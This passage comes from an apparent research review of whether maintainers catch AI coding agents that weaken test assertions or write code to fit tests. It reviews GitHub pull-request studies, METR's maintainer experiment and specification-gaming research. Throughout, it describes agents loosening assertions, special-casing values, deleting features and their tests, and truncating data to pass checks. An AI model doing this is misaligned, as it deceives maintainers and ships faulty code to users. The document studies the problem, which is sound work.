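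Agreement between the two raters was weaker in the third study, with a kappa of 0.605. They disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases, which a third person resolved. The raters found no clear reason for 151 of the pull requests, so test-related objections could be missing from the labelled half because reviewers never wrote them down.

Rejections for failing tests also give little evidence of whether reviewers catch weakened tests. A maintainer can close a pull request over a failed check without opening the test file, and a loosened assertion that no longer fails can't be the reason for such a rejection. A large number of these rejections is therefore evidence about agents that didn't get past the tests.

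In a regression by Ehsani and colleagues, each additional failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, while the number of review comments had no significant association. Harder tasks may lead to both failed checks and rejections, so this doesn't prove that passing CI causes a merge. But if maintainers do rely on CI, a pull request that loosens the failing assertion gains the same advantage as one that repairs the code.

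Abujadallah and colleagues found that fixes with technical problems, nearly all of them CI failures, were the largest, with a median of 293 changed lines. They suggest that an agent making such a large change may also need to adjust the tests, and recommend that developers tell agents which tests to run. Such advice also needs to cover when a test may change, since an agent can adjust a test to match its own bug.

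### Objections to how a test was changed

The clearest example comes from Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, where a reviewer wrote of one pull request, "The changes made to the billing test ts file are entirely wrong". Ehsani and colleagues quote the comment to illustrate rejections for incorrect or incomplete code. The reviewer had evidently read the changed test, and the pull request didn't merge. It isn't clear from the comment whether the agent had loosened a check, copied a bad expected value, broken a test that used to run or made some other mistake.

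Each study assigned one main reason to each pull request, so an objection to a test can be hidden in a broader category such as incorrect implementation. Special-cased code, as in the invoice example, would probably be counted there too. Abujadallah and colleagues illustrate their category for incorrect fixes with a reviewer's remark that "this PR is not doing what it says". A reviewer who noticed that the invoice program returned 107 only for goods worth 100 might write the same thing.

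Still, reviewers seldom seem to give a weakened test as their main reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. None of the three studies has a category for that reason, even though their categories came from the material itself and some are very small. Ehsani and colleagues have a category for two pull requests aimed at the wrong branch, and Abujadallah and colleagues have one for a single breaking change. If reviewers had often objected mainly to a weakened test, at least one of the studies would probably have a category for it.

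That could be because agents seldom weaken tests, because reviewers seldom notice, or because reviewers notice and ask for a correction instead of closing the pull request. We can't tell these explanations apart by looking at rejections. None of the three studies has a category for missing tests either, although missing tests are among the problems that reviewers most visibly fix before a merge.

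### Revisions before a merge

Peralta and colleagues found explicit reviewer involvement in 56 of the 364 merged pull requests they sampled (15.4%). In half of these, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent alone made the revisions, while in the other half a reviewer added commits before the merge. Of the full sample, 79.1% merged without either, and the traces in the remaining 5.5% were too unclear to classify.

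| Agent | Merged pull requests read | Feedback, then agent's revisions | Reviewer's own commits | Share with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 59.2% |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 23.4% |

Nearly all of this involvement is in Copilot's and Devin's pull requests. Codex's users may have asked for just as many corrections before opening their pull requests. These figures cover only revision on GitHub, so they are a poor guide to which agent writes the best first draft.

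The reviewers commonly intervened over missing tests, CI configuration or the project's conventions, and less often over the core function of the change. Peralta and colleagues don't count these separately, so the share about tests is unknown. In their example, a reviewer of a Copilot pull request in Primer ViewComponents, a library of interface parts, added corrective commits and merged the result without sending it back to Copilot.

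Watanabe and colleagues report a much higher rate of revision for Claude Code. They collected 567 of its pull requests, dated 24 February to 30 April 2025, from repositories with at least 10 stars, and matched them with an equal number of human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. Of the 475 Claude Code pull requests that merged, 214 (45.1%) had changed after their first commit, compared with 41.5% of the merged human ones. The difference is not statistically significant.

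The 45.1% and the 15.4% measure different things. Peralta and colleagues required visible feedback followed by changes, or commits from a reviewer. Watanabe and colleagues counted any merged pull request with more than one commit as revised. Haque and colleagues criticise this method because agents often make several commits before opening a pull request. Some of the 214 pull requests counted as revised may therefore not have changed during review.

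Claude wrote some of the revisions. It was a named co-author in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests and in 298 of the 873 later commits. The co-author line does not show whether a developer spotted a fault and told Claude to correct it or Claude kept working after a failed check.

About 48% of the revised pull requests received bug fixes and 29% received documentation changes. Test changes appeared in 35, or 16.4% of the revised pull requests and 7.4% of all merged ones. In one, Claude had added support for a type of graphics hardware to Aleph VM, a system for running virtual machines, without writing tests. A later commit added unit tests for detecting the hardware, generating its settings and handling errors.

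Watanabe and colleagues describe such additions as often substantial, covering unusual inputs and failures that the agent had left untested. Their category also includes edits to existing tests, but they give no example of anyone restoring a check that Claude had loosened. Such a repair might be among the 35, or a rater might have labelled the commit as a bug fix. The raters agreed on only 64.1% of the labels before they settled their differences, so they could easily have put small edits to tests in other categories.

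The two studies support the limited conclusion that some reviewers notice when an agent hasn't written tests and get them added. Missing tests are easier to spot than a weakened assertion, since reviewers can often tell from the list of changed files.

### Later changes to test files

Haque and colleagues used an automated count of file changes, which doesn't depend on the raters' judgement. They compared the test files in each closed pull request's first submission with those in later commits. For Copilot, the first submission ended at the first review request or the first notice that the pull request was ready. For the other agents, it ended when the pull request opened.

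The first column of figures below covers pull requests in which at least one test file changed for the first time after the initial submission. The other two columns cover pull requests whose test files were all in the initial submission. The 59% for Devin and 4% for Codex mentioned earlier are in the middle column.

| Agent | Further test files changed later | Original test files changed again | Same test file changed again more than once |
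|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 34% | 16% |
| Codex | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Copilot | 29% | 45% | 24% |
| Cursor | 34% | 39% | 16% |
| Devin | 39% | 59% | 32% |

In about a third of Devin's pull requests in the last column, the same test file changed at least twice more. Haque and colleagues reasonably treat later edits as a sign that the original tests needed revision, but the edits don't show whether a person or the agent thought so.

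Some of the edits are probably the agent's response to a failed CI run, with no reviewer involved. The gap between the 59% for Devin here and the 23.4% of its merged pull requests with visible reviewer involvement is weak evidence for this, because the first figure covers closed pull requests with tests and the second covers merged ones of every kind in more popular repositories.

A later edit can also make a test worse. Suppose the agent's first submission doesn't change the invoice test, and the test fails in CI. A maintainer asks the agent to fix the failure, and the agent replaces `== 107` with `is not None`. A count of changed files can't distinguish this commit from one in which a reviewer restores the 107.

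Codex's 4% is weak evidence that its first drafts are good, because half of its pull requests that touch tests close within a minute, leaving hardly any time for later edits.

### What changes after a test fails

The most useful record would show, for each failed test, whether the next commits changed the production code or the test. Hoseinpour and colleagues studied suitable cases. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, the study manually analysed 500 agent pull requests with test-related failures and found that runtime failures were more frequent than compilation failures. The most common kinds were failed assertions and unexpected exceptions.

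Many of these pull requests must have reached the point where the invoice example begins, when an assertion has just failed and there are several ways to make it pass. Milanese and colleagues mention only the kinds of failure, not how anyone resolved them, so we can't estimate from their summary how often the agent repaired the code rather than editing the test.

Even a count of edited tests would need careful interpretation, because an agent that deletes a failing test may be doing ordinary maintenance rather than hiding a fault. Milanese and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of six Java programs by Pinto and colleagues, which found that human developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

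If someone traced the 500 failures forward, the number of cases where the test file changed would be a rough upper limit on how many led to a weakened assertion in that file. The cases where only production code changed would still include both real repairs and special-cased code.

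## How often weakened assertions are merged

Nobody seems to have published how often maintainers merge agents' pull requests that weaken assertions. The closest evidence is from Milanese and colleagues, who studied merged Java pull requests and detected no difference between agent-supported and human-authored ones in how often they removed or changed assertions in existing tests. Their dataset has no rejected pull requests, so it can't show how many weakened assertions reviewers stopped.

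### The survival rate

The survival rate is the share of proposed pull requests with a weakened assertion that merge with the weakened assertion still in them. Let W mean that a pull request contains a weakened assertion and M that it merges. If nobody repairs the assertion during review, the survival rate is P(M|W), the probability of a merge given a weakened assertion. Bayes' theorem expresses it through three quantities that a researcher could count:

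P(M|W) = P(W|M) × P(M) / P(W)

Here P(W|M) is the share of merged pull requests that contain a weakened assertion, P(M) is the overall merge rate, and P(W) is the share of all pull requests that contain a weakened assertion. Relative survival is the survival rate divided by P(M), which simplifies to P(W|M) / P(W). A value below 1 means that maintainers merge pull requests with weakened assertions less often than average.

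In an invented set of 10,000 closed pull requests, 6,200 (62%) merged. Weakened assertions appear in 400 of the 10,000 (4%) and in 186 of the 6,200 merged pull requests (3%). The survival rate is 0.03 × 0.62 / 0.04, or 46.5%, which equals 186 / 400. Relative survival is 0.03 / 0.04, or 0.75.

A researcher who collects only merged pull requests would find the 186 but miss the other 214. The table holds the merged pull requests constant and varies only the number of proposed pull requests that contain a weakened assertion.

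| Proposed with a weakened assertion | Merged with it | Survival rate | Relative survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 of 10,000 (1.86%) | 186 of 6,200 (3%) | 100% | 1.61 |
| 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 186 of 6,200 (3%) | 62% | 1.00 |
| 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 186 of 6,200 (3%) | 46.5% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 186 of 6,200 (3%) | 18.6% | 0.30 |

Reviewers stop none of the weakened assertions in the first row and more than four in five in the last. If every rejected pull request contained a weakened assertion, the survival rate would be about 5%, so looking only at merged pull requests rules out almost no survival rates.

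When reviewers have weakened assertions repaired, the measured merge rate depends on which version of the pull request a researcher labels. Suppose 400 pull requests weaken an assertion in their first version, and 186 of them merge with the assertion still weakened. Of the other 214, 60 merge after reviewers have the assertion restored, and the rest don't merge. The survival rate of the weakened assertions is 186 out of 400, or 46.5%. A researcher who labels the first version and looks up the outcome would count 246 merges out of 400, or 61.5%. One who labels only the final version would miss the 60 repaired pull requests and get 186 out of 340, or 54.7%.

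Such errors could be common, because Haque and colleagues found that later commits often revise the tests in an agent's first submission. An agent may also weaken an assertion only after CI has failed, in which case the first version doesn't contain the change. To match the definition, a study has to include a pull request if any version on GitHub had the weakened assertion, and count the assertion as surviving only if the merged version still has it.

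### Test changes in merged Java pull requests

The largest relevant dataset, from Milanese and colleagues, has 18,375 agent-supported and 95,759 human-authored pull requests, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026, from 391 Java repositories with at least ten of each kind. Codex, Copilot and Claude Code were each used in 5,000 to 7,100 of the agent-supported pull requests, and Cursor and Devin in very few. Two in five of the agent-supported pull requests were merged in the last two months, so the dataset reflects more recent agents than AIDev-pop does.

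Most of the repositories are small, with a median of three stars and three people who open pull requests. Agent-supported pull requests merged after a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for human-authored ones. Many of the merges in this dataset therefore probably involved little review.

Milanese and colleagues compare agent-supported and human-authored pull requests with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each repository its own baseline and its own difference between the two groups. The model also controls for the size of the change, so its odds ratios compare pull requests of the same size in the same project. With all repositories pooled, 60.1% of agent-supported and 59.4% of human-authored pull requests change tests. Within repositories, the odds of changing tests are 1.65 times as high for agent-supported pull requests. The pooled difference is much smaller because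 agents do much of their work in projects that test less.

The study compares the test code just before and after each merge and records whether the pull request added, modified or deleted any individual test. It also checks whether each test calls production code that the same pull request changed. The table gives the odds ratios, with the difference in percentage points for a typical repository in brackets.

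| Tests concerned | Adds a test | Modifies a test | Deletes a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in pull requests that change only tests | 1.50 (+6.6) | 0.70 (-6.5) | 0.51 (-3.5) |
| Tests that call production code changed in the same pull request | 1.56 (+8.8) | 0.76 (-4.7) | 0.77 (-0.9) |
| Other tests in pull requests that also change production code | 1.58 (+10.4) | 0.73 (-7.9) | 0.61 (-2.5) |

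All nine differences are statistically significant. Agent-supported pull requests add tests more often, and modify or delete them less often, in every row.

The invoice example belongs in the middle row because the agent rewrites the function that computes totals and then edits a test that calls it. In a typical repository, among pull requests that change both production code and tests, 21.7% of the agent-supported ones modify such a test, compared with 26.4% of the human-authored ones. Agents therefore have somewhat fewer opportunities to weaken an existing test in this situation, but they could still weaken more tests overall if they weaken the tests they edit more often than people do.

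The gap in deletions is smallest in the middle row. A pull request that removes a method also has to delete the tests that call it, whether a human or an agent wrote the change. Milanese and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with agents deleting tests mainly when the change requires it, although they didn't check that the methods had been removed. Deletions also occur mostly in large changes. Among pull requests of 1,000 lines that also change production code, 14.2% of the human-authored ones and 9.2% of the agent-supported ones delete a test unrelated to that code.

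### Assertions in the tests that agents modify

Milanese and colleagues then examined 57,858 modified tests from agent-supported pull requests and 336,752 from human-authored ones, comparing the text of the assertions before and after each pull request. The shares below are the model's predictions for a typical pull request in a typical repository.

| Change to an existing test | Agent-supported | Human-authored | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
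|---|---|---|---|
| At least one assertion added or rewritten | 23.5% | 19.6% | 1.31 (1.09 to 1.57) |
| At least one assertion removed or rewritten | 14.0% | 13.9% | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.20) |
| Every explicit check lost | under 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.008 (0.001 to 0.056) |

A rewritten assertion counts in both of the first two rows, as one removal and one addition. If an agent replaces a check for the exact invoice total with a check that the total exists, the test counts as having gained an assertion. The 1.31 therefore doesn't show that agents make existing tests stricter.

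The odds ratio of 1.01 is the most relevant result here, and it is fairly precise. It is compatible with agents having between 15% lower and 20% higher odds than people of removing or rewriting an assertion. But it covers every kind of rewriting. Agents and people could edit assertions equally often while one group mostly corrects outdated values and the other mostly loosens checks. Milanese and colleagues say that their counts don't measure whether a change strengthens or weakens a test.

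The counts also miss some weakened tests. Suppose the invoice test stores 107 in a variable named `expected` and compares the total with that variable. An agent can weaken the test without changing the assertion's text by changing the stored value to 108, marking the whole test as disabled, or setting the invoice's net amount to 0 so that the tax no longer matters.

The third row covers the clearest case, tests that had at least one explicit check before the pull request and none after it. An explicit check here is an assertion, a check that the code called a mock, or a declared expectation of an error, and it must be in the test's own body. This happened to 458 (0.79%) of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests and 1,658 (0.49%) of those modified in human-authored ones.

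By these raw shares, agent-supported pull requests strip tests of their checks about 1.6 times as often as human-authored ones. The model's odds ratio of 0.008 suggests a very large difference in the opposite direction. Both figures are misleading because most pull requests strip no tests of their checks and a few strip many. A single pull request that stripped 200 tests would account for nearly half of the 458 tests that lost their checks.

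The odds ratio describes a typical repository, where such losses are very rare. In an estimated 22% of repositories, agent-supported pull requests cause them more often than human-authored ones. The confidence interval lies entirely above 1 in seven repositories and entirely below 1 in none. The model also couldn't account for the similarity between tests in the same pull request, so the interval around 0.008 is probably too narrow.

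Milanese and colleagues don't treat the 0.008 as evidence that agents lose checks less often. They conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken the tests they modify more or less often than developers do, which seems right. The seven repositories would be a good place to look for weakened tests, but nobody seems to have read the edits there and published what they found.

Even a clear result about merged tests would not show how often agents propose weakened assertions. Suppose agents weaken an assertion in 2% of their pull requests and people do so in 1% of theirs. If maintainers merge those agent pull requests half as often as others, but merge the human ones at the usual rate, about 1% of merged pull requests in each group would contain a weakened assertion. A study like this one would then find no difference. Milanese and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe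 what projects accept after review, including any corrections made in response to reviewers.

### Two smaller samples

Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, had earlier compared 6,582 agent-supported pull requests with 3,122 human-authored ones from AIDev. The pull requests came from repositories with at least 500 stars and code in Java, JavaScript, Python or TypeScript. Two researchers read a sample of 339 agent-supported and 294 human-authored pull requests that touched tests, and recorded how each one changed the tests.

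| Pull requests that also change production code | Agent-supported | Human-authored | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add tests | 232 of 339 (68.4%) | 161 of 294 (54.8%) | 1.79 |
| Modify existing tests | 70 of 339 (20.6%) | 128 of 294 (43.5%) | 0.34 |
| Delete tests | 3 of 339 (0.9%) | 14 of 294 (4.8%) | 0.18 |

The differences run in the same direction as in the later study, but they are much larger for modifications and deletions. The article doesn't mention filtering for merged pull requests, so the sample probably includes rejected ones, but the article doesn't report outcomes.

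The two studies differ too much to be compared as samples from before and after review. Agent-supported pull requests have 0.34 times the odds of modifying tests in the earlier sample and about 0.75 times among merged ones, but this difference doesn't show that maintainers are especially willing to merge agents' edits to existing tests. The earlier study pools all repositories, covers other languages and mostly older agents, and counts whole files, while the later one counts individual tests. The researchers also warn that pooled comparisons, including their own earlier one, may largely reflect which projects the pull requests come from.

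Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted and 31 added tests, but only in merged Java pull requests where the agent's test changes added no coverage and existing tests didn't already run all of the new code. The count therefore need not contradict the finding that agents delete fewer tests. Of the 64 pull requests that changed both production code and tests, which came from at most 10 repositories, 41 had no gain in coverage.

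The size of this group is uncertain. If the 42.2% of cases that were already fully covered means 27 of the 64, 14 pull requests remain, averaging about six deletions each. But Dipongkor and colleagues add that "another 51.2%" edited only the bodies of existing tests, which fits 21 of 41. Since 27 and 21 add up to more than 41, either the groups overlap or the percentages have different denominators.

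With so few pull requests, one large clean-up could account for most of the 82. The selection also favours deletions because it excludes the 23 pull requests in which the agent's tests increased coverage, which probably added most of the useful new tests. There is no human comparison group. The result is therefore compatible with Milanese and colleagues' finding, but it is weak evidence of how often agents delete tests improperly.

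The 21 pull requests that edited only the bodies of existing tests may be more relevant here, since replacing the exact invoice total with a looser check would be an edit of this kind. All 21 were merged, but nobody seems to have sorted out which ones weakened tests and which only maintained them.

### Studies with both merged and rejected pull requests

No published study seems to label weakened assertions in both merged and rejected pull requests. Several studies have part of the necessary data. Banik and colleagues have the outcomes of pull requests and a label for their test code, but the label covers only the lines an agent added, not the ones it removed.

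*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compares review comments on 2,035 accepted and 483 rejected pull requests by agents. Testing was the topic of 5.44% of the 12,191 comments on accepted pull requests and 6.53% of the 2,558 comments on rejected ones. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) but small, and the topic covers any remark about tests, including requests for more of them. Weakened assertions that no reviewer noticed would not appear in these comments, and those cases matter most for measuring how often weakened assertions are merged.

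Rejections don't help much without a label either, because maintainers may reject a pull request with a weakened assertion for an unrelated reason. Peralta and colleagues often found no visible reason for a rejection.

### Why weakened assertions are hard to label

A program can often check whether an edited test now accepts behaviour it used to reject, but judging whether a change in requirements justifies the edit requires knowing what the software is supposed to do.

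For example, when a pull request changes a test's expected invoice total from 107 to 108, the edit looks the same whether or not the tax rate rose. A linked issue may show which is the case, but many pull requests don't link to one.

The old test may also have been wrong. If its author typed 170 instead of 107, an agent would be right to correct the value even though no requirement changed. Raters therefore have to judge the old expected value as well as the new one.

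*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a release owner asks Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a failing test for a word puzzle. Claude refuses because it is the only test, and the puzzle's answer checker would ship without one. Claude then approves a narrower edit that comments out only the failing check and adds a reminder to restore it, and the release owner merges it.

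Claude's instructions forbade changes to tests, so it failed by that standard. But the check was faulty, and no player would have had a correct answer marked wrong either way. Whether the merged test is meaningfully weaker depends on what else the faulty check would have caught.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit that modifies, deletes or narrows an assertion or expected value as reward hacking, whatever the result. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. The study uses this rule because it is unambiguous and researchers can fix it in advance, whereas a rule based on results would depend on who judges whether the final code is correct. The study's counts therefore include some episodes in which the model changed the tests and still produced a correct answer.

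This strict rule suits an experiment in which the agent is told not to change the tests. On GitHub, agents often have good reason to change tests, and the same rule would count every legitimate update as a weakened assertion.

Checks can also move to a helper method, a piece of code that several tests share:

```diff
 def test_invoice_total():
     invoice = Invoice(net=100)
-    assert invoice.total() == 107
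+    check_total(invoice, 107)
```

The test is as strict as before if `check_total` compares the total with 107, but almost useless if it only confirms that the total exists. Milanese and colleagues count only the checks in a test's own body, so they record both versions as having lost every explicit check, and some of their 458 cases may be harmless reorganisation. Their analysis of assertions can also miss weakened tests. If an agent loosens an existing helper, every test that calls it becomes weaker, but the analysis leaves out tests that changed only through a helper.

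Removed features cause a similar problem. Deleting the discount tests is appropriate if the maintainer asked for discounts to be removed. But an agent may remove a feature because it can't make it work, and then delete its tests. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents pull requests with planted violations of a project's rules, such as a forbidden dependency between two parts of the program. Agents working alone often removed the feature instead of repairing it. When a checker also looked for removed features, they kept the feature and rewrote the code. A researcher who treats every test deletion as legitimate when the feature is also gone would miss this behaviour.

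### How to measure survival

A study of how often weakened assertions are merged could start with closed agent pull requests, merged or not, that modify or delete existing tests. Copilot and Devin would be the best agents to study first, because their pull requests usually need someone else to merge them. Codex's users may discard bad test edits before anything reaches GitHub, so a study of its pull requests could miss those edits.

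The researchers would then rebuild every version that the agent or anyone else pushed to the pull request. A program could pick out the versions in which an existing test disappears, gets skipped, or loses or changes an assertion. It should also flag changes to helpers and to files that store expected values. To estimate how much the program misses, the researchers would have to read a random sample of the pull requests it doesn't flag.

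Mutation analysis could help show whether a test has become less strict. Researchers insert small faults into the production code and run the old and new versions of the test against each one. For example, if they remove the tax from the total, the original invoice test fails but the loosened one passes. Milanese and colleagues propose mutation analysis for future work, along with separating agents' initial output from the corrections made during review.

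The method fails when an agent copies a wrong value. A test that expects 108 would fail on almost any fault that changes the total, so it would appear strict even if 108 were wrong. People would still have to read the issue and surrounding code to decide whether the value is right.

Raters shouldn't know whether the pull request merged, since knowing that a maintainer rejected an edit could make it look worse. They also shouldn't see the review discussion before labeling the edit. A reviewer's objection is often the clearest sign that an edit is wrong, so raters who read the comments would find more of the weakened assertions that reviewers caught than of those they missed, and the survival rate would appear too low. Dautovi and Wu avoid part of this problem by classifying only evidence that existed before the decision to merge or close.

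At least two people should label each edit as justified, unjustified or impossible to tell, and the study should report how often they agree. Raters of pull requests have agreed poorly on broader questions about verification, so the third label could be common. The researchers could calculate the survival rate twice, first counting all the edits with that label as weakened assertions and then counting none of them.

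False alarms matter a lot because weakened assertions are probably rare. In the invented set of 10,000, suppose the raters find all 400 weakened assertions but also wrongly label 2% of the other 9,600 pull requests. That adds 192 false cases, of which about 120 merged. The apparent survival rate would then be 306 out of 592, or 51.7%, instead of 46.5%. More false alarms would move it closer to the ordinary merge rate and hide whatever effect reviewers have.

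A rare defect also requires a large sample. To estimate a survival rate of about 46.5% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study needs about 380 pull requests with a weakened assertion. If 4% of pull requests contain one, the researchers have to screen about 9,600. A margin of ten points would require screening about 2,400. These figures assume that pull requests are independent. If decisions within a project tend to be similar, the required samples would be larger.

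Existing data could support a rough first estimate of how often weakened assertions are merged. Dipongkor and colleagues found 1,500 pull requests in Java and Python that modified existing tests, and AIDev records which of them were merged. If 4% of those 1,500 weakened an assertion, the sample would be about 60 pull requests, and the margin of error on their merge rate would be about 13 percentage points. That would be enough to tell whether reviewers stop most weakened assertions or hardly any. The real share could be much lower than 4%, and then the sample would be too small.

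An agent that loosens an assertion has often failed to make its code work, and maintainers may reject the pull request for that reason. Comparing the merge rate for weakened assertions with the rate for all other pull requests would therefore overstate how often reviewers catch the test edit. A better comparison group would be pull requests of similar size, by the same agent in the same repository, that change existing tests for good reason.

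For each weakened assertion, the researchers should also record whether the pull request merged with it, merged after someone restored the check, closed after a reviewer objected to it, or closed for another reason. The last group lowers the survival rate even though no reviewer noticed the problem. The size of that group would show how much of the protection comes from review and how much from closures that would have happened anyway.

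Researchers could avoid the labelling problem with an experiment. They could take real pull requests with strict tests, loosen one assertion in half of them, and ask experienced maintainers to review them all. The researchers would then know which tests were weaker. *Fixed or Deleted?* planted its defects for a similar reason, although it tested agents, not human reviewers. The maintainers would have to consent, since slipping weakened tests into live projects could harm users.

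Such an experiment would measure how well people detect weakened assertions when they know they are in a study and have time to review. The share of weakened assertions that are merged also depends on how often reviewers read the test files. If reviewers catch 60% of the weakened assertions in the test files they read, but read the test files in only a third of agents' pull requests, they catch 20% overall. An estimate for GitHub would need both numbers, but public records don't show which files a maintainer has read.

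## Whether reviewers catch code written to fit the tests

Maintainers who read agents' patches carefully reject many that pass the tests, but we don't know how often they catch code written to fit the tests. Nobody seems to have published a count of such code in merged open-source pull requests. The closest controlled evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of them, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among the maintainers.

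### Wrong code that passes

Suppose the agent that lost the tax step leaves the invoice test alone and writes this instead:

```python
def total(self):
    if self.net == 100:
        return 107
    return self.net - self.discount
```

CI passes and the diff doesn't touch the test file, so a reviewer who looks for loosened assertions finds none. But anyone who reads these lines would probably ask why the code handles 100 separately.

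The agent could also write `return self.net - self.discount + 7`, which passes the same test and looks like ordinary code. To see the fault, a reviewer has to know that the tax is 7% and not a flat charge of 7, or try a second amount, such as goods worth 200, which come to 207 instead of 214. Even then, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent fitted the formula to the test or misunderstood the tax. Customers get the wrong invoice either way, but the difference matters when counting special-cased code.

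*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of both kinds. In one task, a test required one compressed snapshot of a program to be smaller than another. The agent's code cut off the end of the data when it was too long. The result was no longer a valid compressed file, but the test passed because it compared only the lengths. The agent had left a comment about forcing the data to be smaller, so a reviewer who read that line would have had a good chance of catching the truncation.

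In another task, an agent added a way to assign values to selected elements of a list. Its code failed when a list was assigned to itself in reverse order, because it overwrote elements it still had to read. The benchmark's tests used only separate lists. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to think of self-assignment, which many good programmers wouldn't do.

Agents' incorrect code can also pass CI without being written to fit the tests, because often no test runs it. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests executed 61.5% of the lines agents had changed in Java and 27.0% in Python.

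In the closest evidence from real projects, Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 14 changed the program's behaviour on untested inputs. Maintainers do merge such changes, but not every change in behaviour is wrong, and the agents may have introduced the wrong ones by mistake rather than to fit the tests. Automated code checkers don't settle the question either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports that merged fixes by agents often repeat the same literal value or contain overly complex functions, but the three-line special case above does neither.

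### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch for an issue, and an automated grader runs tests taken from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the issues. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest.

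METR's counts for each model total 265 patches that had passed the grader. The remaining 31 match the size of a side check on patches that had failed. In that check, maintainers found that the grader had rejected valid work on one of 27 issues. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between mid-2024 and about September 2025.

The maintainers worked on GitHub and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from agents, though they may have guessed some. It also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, to measure how consistent such decisions are. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but rated around 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections were therefore probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

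To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

These gaps are averages over all the issues, including those where the agent's patch failed the grader. Judging by the published averages, maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the patches that passed. Dividing that share by 0.68 gives about 56%, which fits METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

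The adjusted acceptance rate is uncertain in ways that METR's error margins leave out. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate between about 47% and 69%. Dividing by the baseline is also correct only if maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they wrongly accepted one in ten of those, about 48% of passing patches would have deserved to merge, rather than 56%.

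METR sorted the rejections by their main reason: failure to solve the issue, damage to other code, poor code quality, or undocumented reasons. It plots the shares for each model but doesn't give counts in its text, so it's hard to say exactly how many rejections concerned wrong behaviour and how many concerned style. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, but that phrase isn't in METR's text.

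Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to solve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, more of the problems were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

A looser standard gives some indication of how serious the objections were. When METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap seems to come from patches that were nearly ready and the rest from patches with larger problems, though those could still have been quality problems.

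METR's categories don't include special-cased code, and the patches may have contained little of it. SWE-bench scores patches with hidden tests, as Qi and colleagues note, so an agent could fit its code only to the project's existing tests or to its guess about the hidden ones. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about wrong or poor code that happens to pass. It also can't show how many faulty patches the maintainers missed, because that would require independently checking the ones they accepted.

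### From the experiment to ordinary review

It seems that careful readers often find plenty to object to in code that passes tests. METR found a gap between the grader and the maintainers in all three projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest after adjustment.

The rejection rate probably doesn't apply to GitHub, mainly because METR asked these maintainers to review the patches. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and had them give structured feedback on every patch. On GitHub, most merged agent pull requests have no recorded review by a second person. Qi and colleagues studied performance fixes in projects that had merged over 91% of their other agent pull requests, and found that 97% of Codex's merged fixes had no third-party review.

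The patches in METR's sample were also easy to read. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, while the median Codex pull request that touches tests changes 133 lines and the median for the other agents is higher. A special case for an invoice of 100 is much easier to spot in 17 lines than in several hundred.

The maintainers' verdicts were also harsher than the eventual outcome would have been, because the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback. In an ordinary pull request, a maintainer who notices the flat charge of 7 can ask for a percentage and merge the corrected version.

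The maintainers couldn't run CI, because the patches applied to old versions of the projects. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. This may have made the maintainers less suspicious of wrong behaviour, as a passing CI result might. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, although asking for a second test case is a simple way to expose special-cased code.

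### Test-fitting in the laboratory

Laboratory studies leave little doubt that models sometimes write code to fit tests, and that how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), models attempted programming problems in which one of the unit tests expected a wrong answer. Correct code fails that test, so code that passes every test must have been written to fit the wrong one. Models had three attempts, saw the expected and actual results after each, and in the default version could decline to submit anything.

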